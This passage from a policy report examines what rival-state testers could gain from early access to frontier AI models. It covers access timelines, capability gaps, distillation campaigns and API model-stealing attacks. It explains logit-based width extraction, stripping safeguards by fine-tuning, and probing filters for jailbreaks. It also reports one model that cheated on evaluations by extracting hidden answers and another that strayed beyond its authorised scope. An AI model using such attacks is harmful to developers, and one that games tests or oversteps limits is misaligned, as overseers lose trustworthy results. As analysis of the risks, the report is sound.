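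If the two countries traded access, the exchange would also be uneven, because China would get models it can't download, while the United States would often get models it could soon download anyway. China's developers give away much of what American testers would want to see. CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek's models, for example, and Britain's AISI has tested Kimi K3. On 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, were all closed, and the next four were open.

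Americans cannot answer all of Chu's questions by downloading models, however. They can use a finished model's weights to measure what it can do, but the weights contain no record of failed experiments or the laboratory's plans. Conversations with Chinese researchers might reveal some of this. Testing an unreleased model would also give advance warning, which no download can, and that warning would be more useful if the developer never published the weights.

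### Whether China is closing its best models

China was still publishing some of its best models in the second half of 2026, but it was becoming more selective, a change that companies started. According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Alibaba had kept its top model closed for the first time by April 2026, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still releasing theirs, which suggested that Alibaba's reasons were commercial. ByteDance's top models were also closed.

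In July China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). MacCarthy wrote that month that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. Days later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize the "historic opportunity to encourage open-source". China's planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and its standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

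On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed new export controls, the clearest sign of a change. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a top model or the private know-how behind it, such as source code and training techniques. A model would qualify if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), or if it ranked among the world's ten best on a recognised measure.

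ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, that already exceed the parameter limit. The rule would exempt technology that is already public, so K3 would stay available, and companies have an incentive to release their next models before the rule takes effect. The test of being among the world's ten best could cover many more models, because a model would only need to rank highly in one respect, such as training efficiency.

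Under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and developer interfaces, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). An American institute could therefore run black-box tests on a closed Chinese model as a customer, but the developer might need a licence to hand over the weights for white-box study. The American order of June was stricter in this respect, since it treated remote use as an export.

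The public consultation was to run until 15 November, and the final rules may differ. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so yet.

Developers had started to limit their releases before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Alibaba had done much the same in the spring, so the decision may have had more to do with its business than with the government. The changes at Tencent and Moonshot are better evidence of the government's influence. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both releases followed the October draft, which would also ban the export of AI tools that can attack government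 networks or critical infrastructure.

These cuts reduce what Americans can learn from Chinese releases. If a developer removes a model's offensive abilities before release, the public version doesn't show how good China's laboratories are at building them, and a version that still has them may exist in Beijing. Mutual testing would then be more useful to Washington than it was when DeepSeek published R1. China would still gain more from it as long as other strong Chinese models are free to download and the leading American ones are not.

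### How Beijing sees Mythos

Chinese officials have treated Claude Mythos as a danger. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article that named it and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model. He wrote that the two models marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find software vulnerabilities and develop malware, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He gave no example of an attack, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026).

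Chen complained about what the models can do. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that summer that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic was denying it to China for "normal purposes", according to The Business Times. Together, the complaints about capability and access suggest why Beijing might see the denial itself as a threat. If a government believes a rival has a powerful tool for finding flaws in the government's own networks, but can't examine the tool, it doesn't know what to repair first. This worry may have prompted the request in Singapore.

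Other signs suggest that China does not simply want access. MacCarthy reported that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they say let the United States monitor what users do. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that Beijing worries about American AI companies collecting customers' data and sharing it with the US government or military. But a government can want its own specialists to examine a model under controlled conditions and still forbid everyone else to type company secrets into it.

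Beijing's anxiety counts against the view that early access is worth little. If Chinese officials expected to have the same abilities at home within a few months, they would have less reason to care that Anthropic had refused them access. But they may be overestimating Mythos, or using the refusal as a grievance before a summit.

The refusal may also hurt Washington. Worries about Mythos and similar models have strengthened China's efforts to protect its own AI, according to The Straits Times. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that when an American safety proposal is also meant to preserve America's lead, Beijing is likely to weigh its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. If Chinese officials respond to American restrictions by keeping more Chinese models in the country, American evaluators will lose some of the free access they have had so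 far.

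## How long a head start lasts

How much a rival gains from early access depends partly on how early the access is. For any single fact about a model, three dates set the limit. Call *a* the date on which the tester learns the fact, *r* the date on which the public learns it, and *d* the date on which the rival would have found it out by other means, such as building a similar model or spying. Then:

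head start ≤ min(*r*, *d*) − *a*

Here min(*r*, *d*) is the earlier of those two dates. The formula is this report's own and only restates the definition of a head start in symbols.

Suppose a tester learns on 1 May that a new model can break into a common type of office router. The rival's own laboratories would discover this in September. If the developer announces it on 20 May, the head start is at most 19 days. If the developer never announces it, the head start can last until September.

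The result is a maximum because the tester may not report home immediately, and the state may then need more time to understand the report. If the public learns a fact before the tester does, there is no head start. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published an assessment of DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025 without DeepSeek's involvement, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Anyone had been able to download the model's weights since December 2024.

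Each fact about a model has its own dates. The public may learn on launch day that a model exists, learn its score on some test a month later, and never learn what the testers saw in confidence. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR may freely publish the parts based on information that is now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. For facts that remain confidential, *r* may never arrive, even though the model itself is on sale.

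### How early testers get a model

Some developers use a model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, to report when outside testers got access. Evaluators sometimes give dates too. The Substack writer miclchen compiled these figures using Claude in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and spot-checked them, so a few entries may be wrong. The table gives the figures for 2025 and 2026 and, where the dates allow, the time between first access and release.

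| Model | Release | Tester | First access before release | Length of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | not given | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | not given | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | not given | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | less than a week |
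| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | 15 days | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | not given | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 21 days | 8 days |

For models whose access and release dates are both known, testers first got the model one to four weeks before release. METR confirms the four-week figure for GPT-5 in its own report. Many other models had outside testers but no published access dates, so the models in the table may not be typical.

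These periods are short even for testing. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. If developers followed the code, a tester would usually get a model about as early as METR got GPT-5.

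Developers have sometimes given outside testers access for much longer before release. OpenAI gave the outside experts it recruited to attack GPT-4o access to versions of the model from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch. A rival's expert who joined such a group would learn more and learn it sooner than an institute that received the nearly finished model.

Testers also get access to a model before they know what it can do. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its public release on 7 August, but did not have preliminary results until 1 August, six days before the release.

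For METR's usual test, staff connect the model to tools, adjust the set-up on practice tasks, run about 1,000 attempts and then look for attempts in which the model cheated. This typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A tester working for a rival state would lose that much of the head start if they needed a careful measurement, but if they saw the model do something astonishing on the first day, they could report it the same day.

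METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before its release. A Chinese tester on the same schedule could have given DeepSeek a head start of at most nine days in copying o1, which would have made little difference to a project that took months.

### Mythos Preview

How long a head start lasts depends heavily on the fact in question, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026. METR tested an early version for a limited period in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to selected partners. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to the public.

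A rival's tester who, like METR, had the model at some point in March would have had it between one and just over five weeks before the announcement, depending on the day. That was the longest possible head start on the news that an AI model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The head start on the model's existence would have been shorter, because a data leak revealed it in March and Fortune reported it that month, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026).

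Some details took longer to come out. On 8 May, a month after the announcement, METR published an estimate that Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert at least 16 hours. A tester who made the same measurement in March would have had the figure five to ten weeks before it was published.

Ordinary customers waited even longer to use a model of this class. They got access on 9 June, ten to fourteen weeks after the March test, but the June export controls soon interrupted it. They also got less than a tester with an unrestricted version would have had. Nolan reports that when Fable 5's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

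The June release therefore gave the public access to the model's ability to write software and manage long projects, but kept its hacking ability restricted. In November, *r* had still not arrived for unrestricted use of that ability. A tester's March list of software flaws could still have been useful then, because people without access to such a model would have struggled to reproduce it.

OpenAI may have shortened this head start when it released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on simulated attacks on company networks. If so, a rival could have bought access to similar hacking ability between three and eight weeks after the March test. In the formula, that date is *d*, because the rival would have learned from a different model. How much a customer could learn would depend on GPT-5.5's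 safeguards.

### Restricted and cancelled releases

The argument that the advantage is small depends on capabilities becoming public within months. GPT-6 Astra, like Mythos Preview, was an exception in 2026. OpenAI began rolling it out in September but limited its full cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported. As with Mythos 5.1, what an outside tester learned from the restricted functions could stay exclusive long after the launch.

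Some models are never released. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician of May 2026 as unreleased. It says leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

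If the developer never reveals a fact, *r* drops out of the formula and the limit becomes *d* − *a*. A rival whose tester had worked with a cancelled model would keep its head start until one of its own laboratories built a comparable model. But news reports can reveal part of what the tester knew, such as that the model exists and why the company held it back. The developer can reveal more if it fixes the problem and releases a successor with the same abilities.

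Developers are most likely to restrict or cancel a model when the tests go badly. A foreign tester would therefore have the longest head start on the models with the most alarming results, because the public doesn't get them. The one-to-four-week gaps in the table would be a poor guide to these cases, because they come from models that developers released.

### How far behind a rival's developers are

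How long a head start from an unreleased or restricted model lasts depends mainly on how soon a rival could build its own equivalent. Several groups have estimated how far Chinese models, or open-weight models generally, trail the best American ones, but their methods and results differ.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It kept some of the problems out of public view, so that no developer could have trained on them. Combining such results is difficult because some problems are much harder than others. CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each problem's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a problem has difficulty δ, the model solves it with probability

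1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI placed the models on a single scale of ability, giving the five fields equal weight, and compared release dates. A model has a one-half probability of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the probability rises towards one as ability increases. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

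On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given problem. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times higher. On a problem that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than nine times in ten. The gap varied by subject. On a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%, but on hacking challenges they got an estimated 32% and 71%.

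DeepSeek's own figures show a smaller gap. CAISI says that on the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at three to six months. CAISI is an American government office and has no reason to flatter a Chinese company, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and its use of private problems is also an advantage.

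Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the overall leader from January to late May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

Epoch set a low bar for counting an open-weight model as having caught up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its data, and the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Epoch also warns that its figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release everything they have.

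Epoch compared open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models in its data, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, are Chinese. However, China's closed models could be more advanced than its open ones, and Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models.

The estimates for cybersecurity matter most here. Britain's AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview completed in April, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the gap at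 four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months, based on a newer Chinese model.

AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the four-to-eight-month range did apply to Mythos Preview, Chinese developers would match it between August and December 2026. A tester who had used it in March would then have a head start on unrestricted use of roughly four to nine months, unless GPT-5.5 ended it sooner. The security company Palo Alto Networks first guessed that attackers would have comparable tools within six months of the launch, but by May expected them considerably sooner.

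All these estimates are much longer than the one to four weeks between testing and an ordinary release. When a developer releases a model in full, the public nearly always learns what it can do before a rival could have built a similar one, so *r* determines when the head start ends. The rival's own progress matters mainly when the developer holds something back.

The published lags may overstate or understate a rival's delay. They compare one public release with another, so a rival's laboratory may have reached the same level privately some months sooner. But rivals can also learn from American models once those are on sale. If a developer never released a model or announced what it could do, a rival would have no example to aim at and might take longer than any of these estimates suggest. A tester's report on the model would then be worth more.

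### What four weeks are worth

METR's measurements allow a rough estimate of how much progress fits into a head start. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Suppose that this length doubles every four months. Four weeks is 28 of about 122 days, or 0.23 of a doubling, so the length grows by a factor of

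2^(28/122) ≈ 1.17

If today's best model can handle ten-hour tasks, the best model four weeks later would handle tasks of about 11 hours 40 minutes, or about 17% longer. A rival that learned of the newer model four weeks early would know of that improvement before release.

Four weeks' notice would do little for a rival that is eight months behind. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the rival's models handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader's. If its developers could turn that notice into four weeks of extra progress, which few laboratories could do, they would still be about seven months behind, and the leader's models would handle tasks 3.4 times as long as theirs instead of four times.

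A tester would also have trouble measuring a difference of 17%. METR's uncertainty range for Mythos Preview's time horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours, partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks take an expert 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR got a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. A foreign intelligence service that received them a month early would have learned that the model was good at long tasks and cheated often, but not how good it was.

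The arithmetic is based on steady progress, but models don't always improve steadily. AISI describes the cybersecurity advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. Four weeks' notice of such a jump is worth more than four weeks of average progress, especially to people protecting a network. But a developer trying to catch up will usually find a bigger jump harder to copy.

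### When a rival lacks computing power

Advance knowledge can't shorten the part of a delay that comes from a shortage of chips. Suppose a Chinese laboratory needs six months to work out how to build a certain model and eight months to get enough chips to train it. It can do both at once, so it can start training after eight months. If a tester's report cuts the research to five months, the laboratory still can't start any sooner because it has to wait for the chips. The same report would save a full month if the laboratory already had the chips.

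Real laboratories have more choice than this. After hearing news from a tester, a laboratory could take chips from a less promising project or drop an experiment that would have failed. But hearing that an American company has done a bigger training run is of little use to a laboratory that already knows bigger runs produce better models and is using every chip it can get.

It is uncertain how much of China's delay comes from a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure it calls speculative, and that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-5's 150. The index may overstate Kimi K2.5's ability, but Moonshot evidently made up for much of the difference in computing power with better methods.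 Four weeks' notice that GPT-5 existed would not have given Moonshot those methods, although information about how OpenAI had trained the model might have helped.

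## What a tester can learn about a model's design and training

A rival that wants to copy a model needs to know how the developer built it, and a tester might find out some of this. How much the tester learns depends on how far the host lets it look into the model and which documents the host provides. The host decides these separately, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines them in three access levels. Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, Access Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and Access Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

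The paper considers ordinary outside evaluators and is meant to help companies meet the European Union's code of practice. It argues that such evaluators are unlikely to leak trade secrets and that known safeguards can contain most of the risk. Those conclusions may not hold for a rival state's testers, whose own government may want the secrets, but the paper's account of what each level of access exposes still applies to them.

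### Black-box access

A black-box tester sees only the model's output, but can see more of it than a customer does. Access Level 1 lets testers read the raw chain of thought, the full reasoning that OpenAI hid from o1's customers. Rivals want this reasoning because they can train their own models on it, and a tester with this access would not have to extract or reconstruct it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

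Access Level 1 also includes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at various points during training. A tester could run the same tests on several checkpoints to see when an ability appeared. If a model became good at hacking only in the last stage of training, the tester would not know what the developer did in that stage, but a rival's researchers would know which stage to study.

A tester can learn little about a model's architecture from its written answers. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on commercial AI services, describes one team that timed an OpenAI model's responses and worked out that it was "decoder-only". Most chatbots are of this general type, so a competitor would have gained almost nothing.

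Testers can recover some training data, because models sometimes repeat passages from it word for word. The survey describes an attack that made ChatGPT do this about 150 times as often as in normal use. But these passages don't show how much of each kind of text the developer used or how it filtered the data. Methods for determining whether a given text was in a model's main training data did barely better than guessing in a large evaluation.

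The documents provided at Access Level 1 may be more useful to a rival than the model's answers. They include the design of the model's safety filters, the logic it uses to refuse requests, and figures on how well the filters work. This information could help a rival find a universal jailbreak, though it doesn't help anyone build a model.

### Why word probabilities reveal part of the design

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one "token", which may be only part of a word). Before each word it computes an internal vector, a list of numbers that condenses what it has read so far. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for every word in its vocabulary:

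scores = *W* × *h*

Here *h* is the internal vector and *W* is the matrix, which is part of the model's weights. The vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. In one of Meta's Llama models, for example, it has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 words. The vector's length is called the model's width, and many companies keep it secret.

Consider a toy model with five words and an internal vector of length two, (*x*, *y*). Suppose its matrix gives "tea" the score *x*, "rain" the score *y*, "stone" *x* + *y*, "lamp" 2*x* + *y*, and "door" *x* − *y*. A tester who knows none of this sends three prompts and gets these scores:

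| Prompt | tea | rain | stone | lamp | door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

Row C is twice row A plus row B. For "lamp", 2 × 4 + 7 = 15, and the same rule works in every other column. If the five scores could vary freely, a match like this would be very unlikely. Any further prompt the tester sends will also produce a row that is some mixture of A and B. Only two of the rows are independent, so the internal vector has length two. The vectors behind the three rows are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). If the vector had three numbers, row C would almost certainly not have been a mixture of A and B, and the tester would have needed a fourth row to see the pattern.

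The same reasoning works for a real model. The tester collects rows until each new row is a mixture of earlier ones, and the number of independent rows is the model's width.

Models turn their scores into probabilities, and those are what a tester usually sees. The probability of word *i* is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₙ))

where *s*ᵢ is the word's score and *n* is the size of the vocabulary. The logarithm of *p*ᵢ is the score minus an amount that is the same for every word in the row. The tester can remove that amount by subtracting the row's average, and then count independent rows as before.

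Rounding makes the pattern less exact, so researchers look for the point at which new rows add almost nothing. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on six models whose widths were already public. For five of them, the estimate was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes designs that produce the opposite error, in which the count is higher than the number of dimensions that carry information.

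### The attacks of 2024

In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues used this method on five of OpenAI's commercial models, with the company's permission. OpenAI's service gave customers the probabilities of only the few most likely words, but it also let them raise or lower the scores of words they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the full list by combining these two features.

Researchers spent about $1 on queries to find that a model called ada had a width of 1,024, and $2 to find that babbage had a width of 2,048. For another $4 and $12, they recovered each model's whole final matrix, apart from a transformation that outputs can't reveal. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the final matrices of those two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed all the widths and asked the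 researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs for less than $1,000 and measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs could only have raised the count. Since known models of that width mostly have about 7 billion parameters, the researchers thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about as many for each word. But they warned that the total could be much higher if the model used only part of its weights at a time, as many models do.

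A competitor could do little with a model's final matrix or its width. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the matrix and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. Finlayson and colleagues said that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. Laboratories choose a width by experiment, so knowing a rival's would save a few experiments at most. The valuable secrets are the methods that get more ability out of the same chips, and a model's width reveals almost nothing about them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

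Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. Providers have since restricted both probability lists and score adjustments, according to *From Models to Services*. These restrictions also affect ordinary customers, who used score adjustments to block unwanted words, for example. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes instead to disturb the scores to hide the model's width.

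### Grey-box access

A grey-box tester may have access that customers have lost. Access Level 2 includes word probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues warn that testers could use them to work out a model's width and size.

If the host provides the full list of probabilities, the tester doesn't need unusual queries. The model computes a new list for every word it writes, so a 1,000-word answer gives 1,000 lists. For a model with a width of 10,000, a dozen such answers would normally provide enough lists for extraction. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to detect extraction from its systematic queries, but this method wouldn't need any. A host could prevent it by providing only the probabilities of the few most likely words and not letting testers adjust scores.

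A tester who sees several versions of a model can also learn something about how the developer updates it. Finlayson and colleagues found that the pattern of a model's outputs works as a signature. If the probabilities change but the signature doesn't, the developer has probably changed the hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If both change, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. A rival could use the signature to judge whether an American company's new version is a major advance or a small revision, which is more useful to an intelligence service than knowing the model's width.

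Access Level 2 also lets testers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. In one study in the survey, researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Testers at this level also see how the safety filters respond to each request, so they can learn what a filter reacts to by rewording a forbidden request and watching the response.

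OpenAI and Anthropic have already given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores, known vulnerabilities and design details. The companies have been less open about training data. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had told evaluators more than Access Level 1 requires, such as which topics and sources it had left out.

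### White-box access

A white-box tester who can record the computations in every layer will learn most of the architecture, including how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect. The weights are much more valuable, but the host can keep them on its own machines.

It is less clear whether such a tester could reconstruct the weights. Charnock and colleagues list this as a risk. Carlini and colleagues note that existing methods recover whole models only when the models are small and simple, but those methods were meant for outsiders who see only the final output. A white-box tester can also see a layer's inputs and outputs. If the layer just multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, the tester can calculate that matrix from enough recordings of those inputs and outputs, using the same algebra as in the toy case. Reconstructing a whole model would take a huge number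 of recordings, so the host can prevent it by not letting recordings leave the building.

As with open-weight models, the weights wouldn't show how the developer trained the model, but the host's documents might. At the comprehensive level, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose the make-up of the training data, the contractors who supplied human data, the rules for filtering data and the methods for generating artificial data. They acknowledge that competitors could copy these methods. A rival with enough chips could gain more from this information than from querying the model.

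Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company worried about trade secrets could give testers deeper access to the model and tell them less about how it was made. American developers could, in principle, let Chinese experts study a model's internal computations under supervision without giving them any documents about its training. As of January 2026, though, the researchers knew of no closed model on which outside evaluators, even friendly ones, had tried white-box methods.

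Testers also talk to the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on know-how without meaning to. A Chinese tester might notice, for example, that the developer's engineers were surprised by one result and bored by another, and infer what they had been trying to achieve.

### Evaluation queries and distillation

Distillation needs many outputs, so it matters how many a tester gets. Developers rarely publish testers' quotas, but the size of some evaluations is known. METR's usual test involves about 1,000 attempts, and AISI has 350 short cybersecurity tasks. One attempt can take many exchanges, because the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The table compares these tests with the three distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, using a guess of 100 exchanges per attempt.

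| Activity | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | 35,000 (if each attempt takes 100) |
| METR's usual test | 100,000 (if each attempt takes 100) |
| DeepSeek's campaign | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot's campaign | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax's campaign | over 13 million |

On this assumption, METR's test is two-thirds the size of DeepSeek's campaign, and MiniMax's campaign was 130 times as large as the test. An evaluation is therefore much smaller than the largest campaigns but still large enough to be useful for copying.

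The content of the exchanges matters too. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers, so that it could train its own model on the grades. An ordinary evaluation would not produce such grades. But Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted examples of Claude writing software and using tools over many steps, and the records of a cybersecurity evaluation contain many such examples.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published on 8 September 2026. They said that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

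The agencies' published case has at least one inconsistency in its dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released that model on 29 September 2025. This is a reason not to rely on the agencies' dates, though it doesn't show that the campaigns are imaginary, since Anthropic described three of them in detail. The day after the agencies made their accusations, China's Commerce Ministry replied that they had no basis. It called distillation a normal practice and said that American developers had used it on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

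Experts also disagree about how much distillation achieves. *From Models to Services* cites an older study that found imitators mostly pick up a model's style and rarely its knowledge or abilities. The American agencies say distillation greatly shortens development and cuts its cost. The recent campaigns were very large and targeted particular skills, which may explain part of the difference. The companies evidently thought the results were worth the effort.

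If Chinese companies can already collect millions of outputs through proxies, a tester's quota adds little for a model that is about to go on sale. Anthropic says that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A tester given the model four weeks before launch could have sent home perhaps 100,000 exchanges, but a campaign the size of MiniMax's could have collected more than that soon after release.

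Kimi K3 may be an example, since the American agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Because of the export controls, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks when Kimi K3 came out. If the agencies are right, Moonshot got the data it wanted from a public model in that time, without a tester's help. But Kimi K3 would then also be weaker evidence that Chinese developers can catch up on their own, which the case against an advantage assumes.

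The quota would matter more if it covered things that proxies can't buy, such as a restricted model, a reduced-safeguard version or raw reasoning. Probabilities also make each query more valuable, because a full list of probabilities gives a model in training more information than the one word the original model chose. The quota would also matter more if proxies became less useful. That may happen, because the agencies urged companies to watch for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits and to share information about suspicious traffic.

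### Protections and what they cost

The simplest protection against copying is a limit on queries. It also makes the results less certain. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, the standard error after *n* attempts, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a model that completes a simulated network attack 30% of the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 14 percentage points after ten attempts and about 5 after a hundred. A host that allows only ten attempts will find it hard to tell whether the next version is more dangerous.

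If a tester can see word probabilities, it can read off how likely the right answer was instead of asking the same question a hundred times, as Bucknall and colleagues explain. A host could therefore allow fewer queries and provide probabilities instead. Doing so could reveal the model's width, but that information is of little value. Probabilities work well for short questions with fixed answers, but not for long tasks in which the model takes hundreds of actions.

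Hosts can also log every query and stop testers who stray from the agreed tests. But they can't use every defence that works against ordinary customers. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the copied data less useful. Doing this to a tester would invalidate the evaluation.

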